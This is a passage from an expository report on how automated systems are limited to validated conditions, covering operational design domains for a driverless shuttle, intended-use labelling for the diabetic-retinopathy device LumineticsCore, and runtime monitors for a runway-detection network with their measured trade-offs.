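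An exclusion saves the least effort when the condition can appear without warning in the middle of a trip. If the operator excludes people directing traffic, the shuttle must still recognise that a person in a yellow jacket is directing traffic and not waiting for a bus, which is a good part of the work of obeying the signals. Excluding snow is far more useful, because the operator can keep the shuttle in its depot when snow is forecast.

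### Deployment area, present conditions, map and tests

Four other things are easy to confuse with the operational design domain. One is the target operational domain, which ISO defines as the set of conditions in which people will expect a system to operate. It describes the place where the system will be used rather than the system itself. If a shuttle can't drive in snow but its route has snow in January, snow is in the target domain but outside the design domain. The operator needs a plan for such conditions, such as a bus with a driver. ISO is not entirely consistent about which domain should be larger. It writes that the target domain will often be larger, then that the design domain can generally be expected to contain the target domain, and finally that either may contain the other. The target domain is usually the larger one for a vehicle that stays in its depot when it snows, and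 ISO asks for extra risk measures in that case.

The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The shuttle exits its design domain when those conditions no longer fit it, so the two must be compared throughout every trip.

A map boundary, or geofence, is only one attribute of an operational design domain, and ISO classifies it as scenery. In a blog post about their paper *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik stress that validating a self-driving car takes far more than geofencing. In the paper, they also note that conditions can change dramatically over short distances. A geofence would keep the shuttle on the right streets but wouldn't address ice under a railway bridge.

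A test scenario adds events to a set of operating conditions. "Wet urban road, dusk, 20 km/h" describes part of a domain. It becomes a scenario when a cyclist swerves round a parked van as the shuttle comes within 15 m. The same conditions can be used in thousands of scenarios, and some useful scenarios lie outside the domain. The ISO draft recommends testing at the boundary and beyond it, for instance to check that the system does not start in conditions it was not designed for.

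### Why nobody can finish the list

Koopman and Fratrik drew on their experience with a variety of projects to try to list everything that engineers should consider when they validate a self-driving car, though they call the result "almost certainly incomplete". US federal guidance had ended its short list of conditions with "other domain constraints", and most of their paper is about what falls under that phrase. Their examples include blue stop signs, temporary traffic rules for hurricane evacuations, chairs that residents use to reserve parking spaces, funeral processions, street dining and low-flying aircraft.

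The items interact, so a longer list would not solve the problem. Koopman and Fratrik arrange them along four axes: the operational design domain, the detection of and response to objects and events, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and fault management. They argue that developers must either handle each combination across these axes safely or exclude it from the intended operation. Suppose the shuttle's domain has 10 attributes with 4 possible values each. That gives $4^{10}$, or about 1 million, combinations. Including 50 kinds of event, 20 manoeuvres and 30 faults raises the total to more than 30 billion.

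Testing every pair of values takes far fewer tests. The 10 attributes form only 45 pairs, which gives 720 pairs of values, and a single test can cover many of them. But a camera might cope with low sun on a dry road, a wet road at noon, and a hill in any light, and still be blinded by low sun reflected off a wet hill. Koopman and Fratrik warn that such combinations can be dangerous even when each part has been dealt with. They also caution against dismissing a combination as unlikely. One that occurs once in a million vehicle-hours would occur about once a month in a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day.

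Some researchers have recently tried to make the combinations manageable by specifying how often they occur. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that tests of a learned system must be representative of its domain as well as complete. Otherwise, two careful testers can report different scores for the same system, just as the shuttle's failure rate changed with the share of rainy hours.

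Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the domain description. The writer states how common each value is on its own and uses simple functions to describe how one attribute depends on another, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then fills in the probabilities of the combinations. From these a tester can draw representative test cases and calculate how many are enough for a given target. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automated trains. It supplies the shares $p_i$ that an ordinary domain omits, and Koopman and Fratrik had already included the expected distribution of conditions in their list. The method helps less with the blinding hill, because a representative sample contains few rare combinations and the model has no entry for a condition that its writer did not think of.

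Even a familiar attribute such as rain can be hard to define. Khastgir's classification defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm per hour, but the rate depends on the period and area over which it is averaged. If rain falls at 30 mm per hour for two minutes in an otherwise dry hour, the average over the hour is 1 mm per hour, which is light, while the average over those two minutes is 30 mm per hour, which is heavy. Weather radar averages over a wide area, so the rain at the vehicle can be much stronger than the reported figure. Khastgir therefore requires writers to state the interval and spatial scale of any rainfall limit, and the ISO draft lets a manufacturer include a duration in the limit, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. Snow is harder to specify because Khastgir grades it by how far a person can see, which may be a poor guide to what a laser scanner can detect.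 In March 2025, BSI, the British Standards Institution, withdrew his specification and replaced it with BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard whose stated scope includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

Premise 2 holds fairly well for a single attribute, because an engineer can state a limit on speed or rainfall so that two people with the right instruments would agree on whether it has been exceeded. The premise is much weaker for the whole list. ISO accepts that no practical design domain will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment, so it asks for objective boundaries and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses one. This works for snow, which the shuttle's domain lists, but not for a condition left off the list by mistake. A shuttle driving into low sun under the original permit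 crosses no written boundary, so nothing triggers a fallback.

A condition can also cause trouble even when it is on the list. Flooded roads are in Khastgir's taxonomy, and they later led to a recall of Waymo's robotaxis. Part of the difficulty is that a written limit does not include a way to check it. ISO says in both the draft and the published standard that the document does not cover monitoring requirements for the attributes. The draft does require an automated system to know their values in near real time, compare them with its domain, and foresee an approaching boundary early enough to act. It does not specify how accurately or quickly the shuttle must measure rain.

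### What outsiders can learn about a domain

Much of this detail stays inside companies. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, found that comparing automated vehicles required detailed study of their domains, specifications and technologies. They consider the ISO hierarchy valuable for specifying a system but too detailed for comparing products, so they propose a short code for that purpose. The shuttle's code would record Level 4, the country, mixed traffic, urban roads, day and night operation in dry or wet conditions, and a speed below 60 km/h. The letter for wet conditions covers both drizzle and cloudbursts, and low sun would have to go into a free-text field. The code would be adequate for a newspaper report, but it is not detailed enough for a town to base a permit on.

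AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, has published a best practice for explaining the domains of driverless fleets to public agencies and the general public. Under it, developers start with the road network, describe its infrastructure, identify the constraints within it, and turn the result into a narrative. A narrative is easier to read than a table of attributes, but it can leave out a depth limit, as the park trial's text did.

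More recent material from operators is informative about results but gives little detail about conditions. Waymo breaks its public mileage down by area, but a regulator would also need the miles and crashes in each kind of weather to recalculate the risk for a wetter city. The August 2026 taxonomy by Shinde and colleagues includes a notice that it does not completely specify any product deployed by Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Companies have understandable reasons for such caution, including liability and competition. But conditional authority depends on someone outside the company being able to compare the permission with the evidence, so a regulator should at least see the full domain in confidence.

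### When the limits apply to a learned component

The shuttle's domain is written in millimetres of rain and degrees of sun, but its pedestrian-detection software receives pixels. Engineers usually train that software on examples because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian in every coat, posture and light. Learned perception therefore tends to be used where conditions are hardest to specify. Koopman and Fratrik point out that engineers traditionally validate a system by tracing each requirement to a test, but with machine learning the training data partly replace the written design, so there may be no requirement to trace. Engineers should at least make sure that the training data and the tests cover all the relevant operating conditions. Wiesbrock adds that when a trained network mistakes a cat for a dog, no programmer can find the faulty line of code and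 correct it.

In guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes operating conditions at two levels. It uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which a whole AI-based system should work, and reserves "operational design domain" for the component that contains the trained model. For a network that finds a runway in camera images, the component's domain might include the distance to the runway, the angle of approach and the image brightness. An aircraft can be well within the system's limits, on a clear day at a permitted airport, while glare on a wet runway takes the image outside the component's limits. Developers who describe both levels have to trace one to the other, which gives them a chance to notice such mismatches.

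## How intended use is defined for a medical device

The manufacturer of a medical device states its purpose, the patients it serves and the people who may use it, whereas the shuttle's domain describes roads, weather and traffic. Medicine is therefore a separate test of premise 2, that someone can state the envelope precisely. The law determines what counts as a statement of intended use, and clinic staff have to apply most of the wording.

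### What counts as a statement of purpose

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation uses the term "intended purpose". Article 2(12) defines this as "the use for which a device is intended" according to the manufacturer's label, instructions for use, and promotional or sales materials or statements, and as specified in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical data). A sales brochure can therefore help define a device's intended purpose.

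Much of the Regulation depends on this definition. Software counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. "Performance" means the device's ability to achieve its intended purpose "as stated by the manufacturer", so the manufacturer's own statement determines what its evidence must show. Article 7 prohibits labels and advertisements from misleading people by suggesting uses outside the purpose for which the device went through its conformity assessment, the check that it complies with the Regulation.

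The US rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from what those people say or write, how the product is designed, and how they distribute it. Suppose a company labels an app "for wellness", but the app's only output is advice to see a specialist about eye disease, and the company sells it only to diabetes clinics. The FDA could use the design and the customer list as evidence of a diagnostic purpose that the company never wrote down. A European regulator applying Article 2(12) would have to start from the company's own materials and statements.

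Under the rule, as the FDA proposed in 2020, a firm's knowledge of off-label use (use outside the authorised labelling) does not by itself create a new intended use. But intended use can change after a product leaves the factory, and a distributor that sells it for a new purpose must supply labelling for that purpose. Under a companion rule, eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions may be inadequate if they omit or misstate the device's purposes.

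### Indications, contraindications and warnings

Labels contain several kinds of limit, although people often use "intended use" for everything on a label. *To buy or not to buy* (Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues, 2021), a set of guidelines for buyers of radiology software, describes the intended use as the problem a product is supposed to solve and the indications as the conditions under which it should do so. A contraindication identifies patients or situations for which nobody should use the device. A warning describes a hazard or weakness that users need to know about even when using the device as intended.

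In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs without a clinician reading them. It was the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, and treatment works best early. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The article uses "autonomous" to mean that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The system's output is a decision about whether to refer the patient to a specialist, who makes the final diagnosis.

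The manufacturer's current US label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, states that the device is intended to automatically detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy. It is limited to adults aged 22 or over who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not previously with retinopathy. The user must be a health care provider, and the photographs must come from one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

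The contraindications exclude patients who are pregnant, who have blurred vision, floaters or uncorrectable vision loss, or who have had retinal surgery, retinal laser treatment or injections into the eye. They also exclude people with certain diagnosed eye diseases and people for whom the camera's light is unsafe. The warnings include statements that the software does not check for glaucoma and will miss some cases of retinopathy, and that staff must immediately retest or refer any patient for whom it gives no result.

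A patient can fall outside a device's indications without having a contraindication. For example, a patient whose doctor diagnosed mild retinopathy last year is outside the indications because of that diagnosis, but she has no contraindication because the list names only more serious forms of the disease. A receptionist who screens patients using only the contraindications would let her through.

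### The trial behind the label

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) is the main evidence for these limits. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. IDx, then the system's maker, paid for it. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

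Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system. After four hours of training, they took two photographs of each of the patient's eyes. The software checked the quality of the photographs within seconds and prompted staff to retake them if necessary. After three failed attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the same eyes with a different camera. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output.

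The software detected 173 of the 198 patients whom the experts found to have more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 90%, or 91% after a statistical correction for how the trial recruited patients. These figures exceeded the targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal test was easier to pass because it required only ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target.

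The intended use matches the trial evidence well. The trial enrolled people aged 22 and over, and the current label sets the same minimum age. The label's contraindications repeat the trial's medical exclusions almost word for word, with pregnancy as the main addition. Hawkins advised limiting a vehicle's operational design domain to conditions in which developers can demonstrate safety, and the manufacturer has largely done the same for this device.

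The statement still leaves out the mix of patients. In the trial, 238 patients received a positive result and 173 of them, or 73%, had the disease. But partway through, recruiters had sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough disease. Suppose only 10% of a clinic's patients have more than mild retinopathy, and the software is as accurate as in the trial. The share of positive results that are correct is then

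$$\frac{0.872 \times 0.10}{0.872 \times 0.10 + 0.093 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

About half of the clinic's referrals would be false alarms, even though every patient met the indications. A false alarm does little harm here, because it leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have anyway.

### How many patients get an answer

Of the 892 people who completed the trial's procedures, 819 (92%) had both a result from the software and a usable grade from the experts. The experts' grade was missing for 40 people, and the software gave a result for 96.1% of the remaining 852. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives slightly different counts in one passage, which would lower that share by about half a percentage point.

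Ten of the 33 patients without a result had more than mild disease, so this group was not obviously healthier than the rest. Counting those ten as missed lowers sensitivity to 173 out of 208, or 83%. Under the label's warnings, staff should retest or refer such patients, so the ten are missed only if the clinic does neither.

The 96% also depends on repeat attempts and drops. Only 64.7% of the trial's patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed drops. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a German diabetes hospital that used neither drops nor repeat submissions. Of 875 patients, 555 (63.4%) received a result. The software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%, and staff could not obtain a full set for the remaining 10.5%.

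That 63.4% is close to the trial's first-attempt figure, which suggests that retries and drops explain much of the gap. The comparison is not conclusive, because the hospital differed from the trial in other ways. Its patients were aged 8 to 92, it excluded nobody who agreed to take part, and staff photographed some patients with a Zeiss camera. These differences did not breach the US label, which did not apply in Germany. Small pupils were a particular problem. Hunfeld and colleagues measured pupils in 141 patients, and only 32% of those whose smaller pupil was under 3 mm across got a result.

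A buyer who read only "96% of patients" would therefore have the wrong expectation for a clinic that does not use drops. The current label says some patients may need them, but the indications mention neither drops nor retries.

### What the software can check

In 2022 the FDA cleared a later version of IDx-DR. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the analysis requires only the photographs. This determines which of the limits the software can enforce.

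| Limit | Who or what checks it | If the limit is broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the retina | The software | It reports insufficient quality |
| Photographs come from a Topcon NW400 | Staff, under the label | The trial's results may not apply |
| Patient is at least 22 and has diabetes | Staff, from records | The software can still give a result |
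| Patient has no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Staff, from records or by asking | The software can still give a result |
| Patient is not pregnant and has no blurred vision or floaters | Staff, by asking | The software can still give a result |
| User is a trained health care provider | The clinic | More photographs may fail |

A patient with floaters can have sharp photographs. The software may report no more than mild retinopathy and recommend another test in 12 months, even though the label's advice for such symptoms is to see an eye specialist immediately. Nothing in the output would show that she should not have been tested. This is equivalent to the shuttle leaving its operational design domain undetected, and a better image-quality check would not catch it.

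The camera limit is an intermediate case. A program could reject files from other camera models, but Digital Diagnostics tells users not to submit them. The German hospital sent photographs from both of its cameras for analysis, so the version there apparently did not block photographs from either camera.

Training affects performance too. The FDA requires a training programme for this type of device, and evidence that the programme works. In a separate test, three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras of the approved model. The software's usable results were the same every time for 23 patients, and one result in ten differed for the other patient. This suggests that recently trained operators get consistent results. Hunfeld and colleagues followed one medical student who was learning the method. The software rejected the photographs of 46.9% of the student's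 patients on the first day, none on the fourth, and 18.8% after a break of 196 days. One student is weak evidence, but a person may gradually fall outside the "trained user" limit even if the label and software stay the same.

### Six elements, and how often they are missing

The EU's definition of intended purpose does not list what a statement must contain, but the international risk-management standard ISO 14971 gives six things a statement should take into account. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) used these as a checklist for AI products with a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in the EU. The table compares the LumineticsCore statement with the paper's counts.

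| Element | In the LumineticsCore statement | Radiology products that gave it, out of 139 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical indication | More than mild diabetic retinopathy | 89 |
| Body part | The retina, by implication | 115 |
| Patient population | Adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | 29 |
| User | Health care providers | 81 |
| Use environment | The Topcon NW400; no clinical setting | 24 |
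| Operating principle | Automatic detection, without a clinician reading the image | 116 |

"Use environment" covers both the clinical setting and the equipment. The setting matters because a tool designed to screen apparently healthy people may be unsafe for patients who already have symptoms. The LumineticsCore statement does not name a setting, although the FDA's summary describes the labelling as meant for primary care clinics. "Operating principle" covers the input, the output and how the user should act on it. Software that sorts a radiologist's queue and software that replaces the radiologist's reading may examine the same scan, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

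In 2022, Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked manufacturers for the intended-use statements of 203 products. They received 157 and had 139 after removing duplicates and discontinued products. Only 7 contained all six elements, and 78 contained three or fewer. One read, in full, "[COMPANY] artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities." A hospital could not tell from this statement whether the product was for chest or wrist radiographs, or for adults or children.

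Disclaimers appeared in 56 statements and contradicted the product's own claims in 13 of them. One manufacturer said its software lists suspected findings on a chest X-ray and shows where they are, but added that it was not for use as a diagnostic device or to help decide how to manage a patient. It is unclear what a doctor should do with the findings under those terms.

These counts could be too high or too low. The researchers gave credit for an element even when the wording was unclear, which makes the statements look more complete than they were. Some manufacturers may also have sent a shorter version than the one in their regulatory files, though a short version is still a problem if it is all that a hospital sees. The newer Regulation does not seem to have fixed the problem by 2022. Statements for products certified under it included the patient population more often (10 of 32, compared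 with 19 of 107 under the older directive) but included the medical indication less often.

Guidance has become more explicit since 2022. The UK regulator, which called vague purposes a "common issue", published advice in 2023 that encourages manufacturers to state these elements. In the United States, the American College of Radiology began asking manufacturers for details of their products the same year and publishes the answers free of charge. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025), a syllabus from four American imaging societies, advises buyers to compare the tested population and its exclusions with their own patients, but notes that this information is sometimes not readily available.

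### How intended use differs from an operational design domain

An intended-use statement can cover surroundings and equipment, as a vehicle's domain does and as the camera requirement shows, but it also limits the purpose, the patient and the user. The shuttle's domain has no rule about why a passenger is travelling, whereas LumineticsCore's intended use depends on the reason for the test. It covers a photograph of an eye taken as a routine check, but not the same photograph taken to investigate blurred vision.

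The shuttle has to check the weather against its domain throughout a trip, whereas a nurse can establish a patient's age and history once, before the first photograph, because these will not change during the test. Some medical limits are therefore easier to apply than "light rain", as long as someone asks the patient for this information.

A manufacturer can also change the legal limits on a medical device's use through what it claims about the device. Hill (2024) points out in *AI in imaging* that regulators treat websites and social media posts as part of a device's labelling. If Digital Diagnostics advertised LumineticsCore for glaucoma, the advertisement could be evidence of a new intended use that the company has no authorisation for. An advertisement for winter trips on the shuttle might be misleading, but snow would remain outside the design domain, because J3016 ties the domain to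 what engineers designed the system to do.

Vehicle and medical device rules also differ in how they treat details left unstated. Under the draft ISO standard for vehicles, a developer who writes only "rain" has included every kind of rain. The EU's definition of intended purpose has no comparable rule, so it does not settle whether a statement that omits age includes children.

### Why a manufacturer might prefer to be vague

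A broad intended-use statement attracts more customers, but a narrow one is cheaper for the manufacturer to support. Hill explains that the amount of performance data regulators require depends on what the manufacturer claims.

The IDx-DR trial's statisticians calculated that they needed 149 patients with more than mild disease and 682 without, 831 in all, to test one camera in one broad group of adults. If a regulator wanted equally strong evidence for three cameras in both adults and children, and no result carried over from one combination to another, the company would need 4,986 patients. This is a worst case, because some evidence does carry over in practice. The manufacturer ran another trial when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which enrolled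 patients at eight primary care sites in 2023.

A broader intended-use claim can still be precise. FDA's *Indications for Use* for EyeArt, a competitor of LumineticsCore, lists three cameras and covers both more-than-mild and vision-threatening retinopathy. A clinic that owns one of the two Canon models on the list can see that EyeArt's indications include its camera and LumineticsCore's do not.

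A vague intended-use statement lets a manufacturer market a device for broader uses than it has tested, without saying anything false. Suppose a company tests its software on chest X-rays of adults and describes it as being for "prioritization of radiographs". An assessor who has just read the test report may take this to mean adult chest X-rays and accept the evidence, while a hospital that has never seen the report may take it to mean any X-ray of any patient. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnostic use" can have a similar effect by weakening the formal claim while the product description still appeals to doctors who want help with diagnosis.

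Van Leeuwen and colleagues did not investigate motives, and careless drafting could explain many of the gaps they found. A strict assessor could in principle remove the advantage of a vague statement by demanding evidence for everything it might cover. All 139 products had a CE mark, so this did not reliably happen. Many may have had no outside assessor, because 52 were in the lowest risk class under the older directive, where manufacturers generally certified their own products.

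## Detecting that a system has left its validated conditions

Premise 3 of the argument for conditional authority is that the system, or someone watching it, can detect in time that it has left its validated conditions. In the shuttle example, which uses invented risk figures, undetected hours outside those conditions contributed about 40% of the risk. LumineticsCore checks only the photograph, so it cannot detect when a patient falls outside the conditions for which it was validated.

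A runtime monitor is a component that accepts or rejects a system's outputs during operation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort such monitors into three types:

- An ODD monitor checks the stated conditions, such as position, speed or weather.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data.
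- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong, using the model's internal values or its output.

Only the ODD monitor checks whether the system has left its validated envelope. The other two types check for problems that can occur inside or outside it.

### One algorithm of each type

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each type for a system that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands.

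Their ODD monitor uses a "landing cone", a set of ranges for six numbers. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, descending on a path angled between 2.2° and 3.8°, and within 4° of the runway's line. Its roll and yaw must be within 10° of zero, and its pitch between −8° and 0°. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply all six numbers in flight. The monitor rejects the image if any number falls outside its range, without examining the image itself. Engineers can read and verify such a rule, which helps with certification.

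The out-of-distribution monitor uses the image rather than the aircraft's position. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. Engineers measure these properties in every training image, fit a probability distribution to each, and set cut-offs at the extremes, such as the lowest and highest 1%. In flight, the monitor rejects any image with at least one property beyond its cut-offs. If the four properties were independent, the 1% cut-offs would reject about 8% of images even when conditions had not changed, because $1 - 0.98^4 \approx 0.08$. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Cars already use related image checks, such as Tesla's degradation detection.

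The out-of-model-scope monitor uses box abstraction. For each rectangular frame the neural network draws around a runway, its last layer before the output produces a list of numbers called features. Engineers run the trained network on its training images, keep the features of the correct detections and sort them into groups. For each group they record the smallest and largest value of every feature, and these ranges form a box. In flight, the monitor accepts a detection if its features lie inside one of the boxes.

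Suppose there are only two features, and three correct detections have the values (2.0, 0.5), (2.6, 0.9) and (3.1, 0.4). The box runs from 2.0 to 3.1 on the first feature and from 0.4 to 0.9 on the second. A new detection at (2.4, 1.7) is outside the box, so the monitor rejects it. If the engineers had also included a mistaken training detection at (5.0, 3.0), the box would have been large enough to include the new one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested the effect of excluding such mistakes. Excluding them raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at 68%.

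A monitor that scores a network's detections has no output to score when the network misses everything. For this reason, *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tests software for outlining organs in scans, reports structures that the software missed entirely as "undetectable failures". For a landing approach, engineers could add a rule that treats an empty result as an error, because there is always a runway ahead. The shuttle could not use that rule for pedestrians, because most stretches of road have none.

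### Three sets that do not coincide

Each monitor tracks a different set of inputs. The ODD monitor tracks the images that meet the stated conditions, and the out-of-distribution monitor tracks those that resemble the training data. The third set is the model scope, which Guérin and colleagues define as all the inputs on which a particular model is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the right one. Nobody can write this set down, because that would require knowing the right answer to every possible input. The set also changes whenever engineers retrain the model.

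A training set can easily include conditions outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues used a public runway dataset made for this task and found that only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images lay inside the landing cone. An out-of-distribution monitor fitted to the whole dataset would have treated many views from outside the ODD as familiar. They removed the images outside the cone before training. Their diagram places both the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD, but they say that this is a choice and that neither has to be there.

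The model scope can differ from both of the other sets. The detector might mistake a taxiway for the runway on an ordinary approach in ordinary light. It might also find the runway correctly when the aircraft is flying over pale sand brighter than anything in its training data, or is rolled at 12°.

Guérin and colleagues report the accuracy of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original test photographs, 80.4% at double the brightness, and 55.2% at triple. It is hard to say at which of these levels a photograph becomes out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every photograph at double brightness would discard about four right answers for each wrong one, and one that accepted every original would let through wrong answers for 6.3% of them.

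### What the runway monitors caught

For their main experiment, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. They did not filter the test set, so it included images from outside the cone.

They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or placed a frame badly. To score placement, they divided the area shared by the detector's frame and the true frame by the total area the two cover, and required at least 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5. A frame of the right size, displaced sideways by a fifth of its width, scores 0.67 and counts as wrong.

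Three metrics describe what a monitor does, each as a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share that are wrong and that the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that are wrong and that it accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that are correct and that it rejects.

None of these is the error rate among the images that the monitor accepts, which matters to anyone who relies on an accepted image. That rate follows from the three metrics:

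$$\text{error rate among accepted images} = \frac{\text{residual hazard}}{1 - \text{safety gain} - \text{availability cost}}$$

The last column below is a calculation from the published table of Dario and colleagues, who do not report it.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
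| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, images that the detector got wrong but the monitors accepted fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of the total. The monitors also rejected images that the detector had got right, which made up 31.1% of the total, so the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%.

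Most of the apparent gain came from accepting fewer images. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced accepted errors from 20.2% to 12.0% of all images, so the monitors' selection accounts for only the remaining 1.5 percentage points of the reduction. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, since the system got 38% of the images it rejected wrong. The out-of-distribution monitor's rate was 21%, hardly more than the 20.2% for the whole test set.

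The value of this halving depends on the fallback. If the aircraft can safely ignore a rejected image and use another instrument, the benefit is real because fewer wrong images reach the controls. If a rejection means abandoning the landing, an operator would be unlikely to tolerate losing two images in five. Dario and colleagues conclude that such levels of availability are too low for safety-critical use.

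The ODD monitor should be judged more leniently. About 78% of the images it rejected were ones the detector had got right, and the metrics count these rejections against it. But under conditional authority, a system has no permission to act outside the cone, however well it might do there, so the monitor should reject images from outside the cone even when the detector gets them right.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other monitors. The detector was a reduced model, and the strict threshold for placing frames counted many near misses as errors. The monitors were deliberately simple. The written ODD also requires clear daylight, good weather, distinctive runway markings and a fully visible runway, but the dataset had no weather records, so the ODD monitor checked only the geometry. The study treats each image independently, whereas a landing aircraft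 captures many consecutive images of the same runway, and errors probably occur in several of them in a row. Finally, the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The detector reportedly found 78.1% of the runways, which implies that it was wrong on at least 21.9% of the images.

### Noise and frosted blur

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left the position and attitude data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the damage. One kind of damage was fog, which the written ODD excludes. Every foggy image was therefore outside the ODD, but the monitor had no sensor that could detect fog.

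The out-of-distribution monitor was most effective at catching errors under Gaussian noise, a random speckle like that of a failing camera, but it rejected nearly every image. At the lowest noise level, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of the images. The monitor caught all of these errors, but it rejected 99.8% of all images, including nearly all of those the detector had got right. At the two higher levels it rejected every image. Rejecting every image is the right response to a broken camera, but at the lowest level the detector was still right about two-thirds of the time.

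The box monitor did badly on the same images. At the highest noise level it accepted about 87% of them, and by the same calculation as before, about 89% of those were wrong. The noise had disrupted the network whose features the monitor relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the image before the network's features.

Both monitors failed on frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. At the middle level of blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images. The two monitors together rejected about a third of all images, but the error rate among the rest was about 41%, slightly higher than with no monitor. The likely reason is that noise adds edges and variety to an image, which the out-of-distribution monitor measures, while a moderate frosted blur leaves the four properties close to normal.

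An operator who had tested only with noise would therefore have been very confident in a monitor that was useless against this blur. Testers have to choose which kinds of damage to try, and their list will be as incomplete as any list of operating conditions.

### Is an unfamiliar input a sign of error?

Out-of-distribution detection became popular because neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Guérin and colleagues made an influential case that it is nevertheless a poor proxy for detecting errors. They knew which images they had altered or taken from other datasets, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They counted how many of two networks' errors it would catch across 27 collections of unfamiliar images.

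When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the model could not identify correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. The missed errors were on familiar images. The results were worse for altered images. With the accuracies given earlier, the model would make 63 errors on 1,000 original photographs and 448 on 1,000 copies at three times the brightness. A perfect detector would reject all the copies, so it would catch 448 of the 511 errors but also discard 552 correct answers.

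*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Some measure the model's uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar but ambiguous image. Others measure distance from the training data in the model's features, but a large distance does not always mean that the input comes from a different distribution. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

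Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to errors, so the best way to detect them may not be the best way to decide when a system should withhold its answer. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares 160 models trained on fetal ultrasound images. Models trained to recognise which scanner had taken an image were best at detecting images from other hospitals with different equipment. But the clinical task was to recognise which part of the fetus an image showed, and uncertainty scores from models trained on that task were better for deciding when to withhold an answer.

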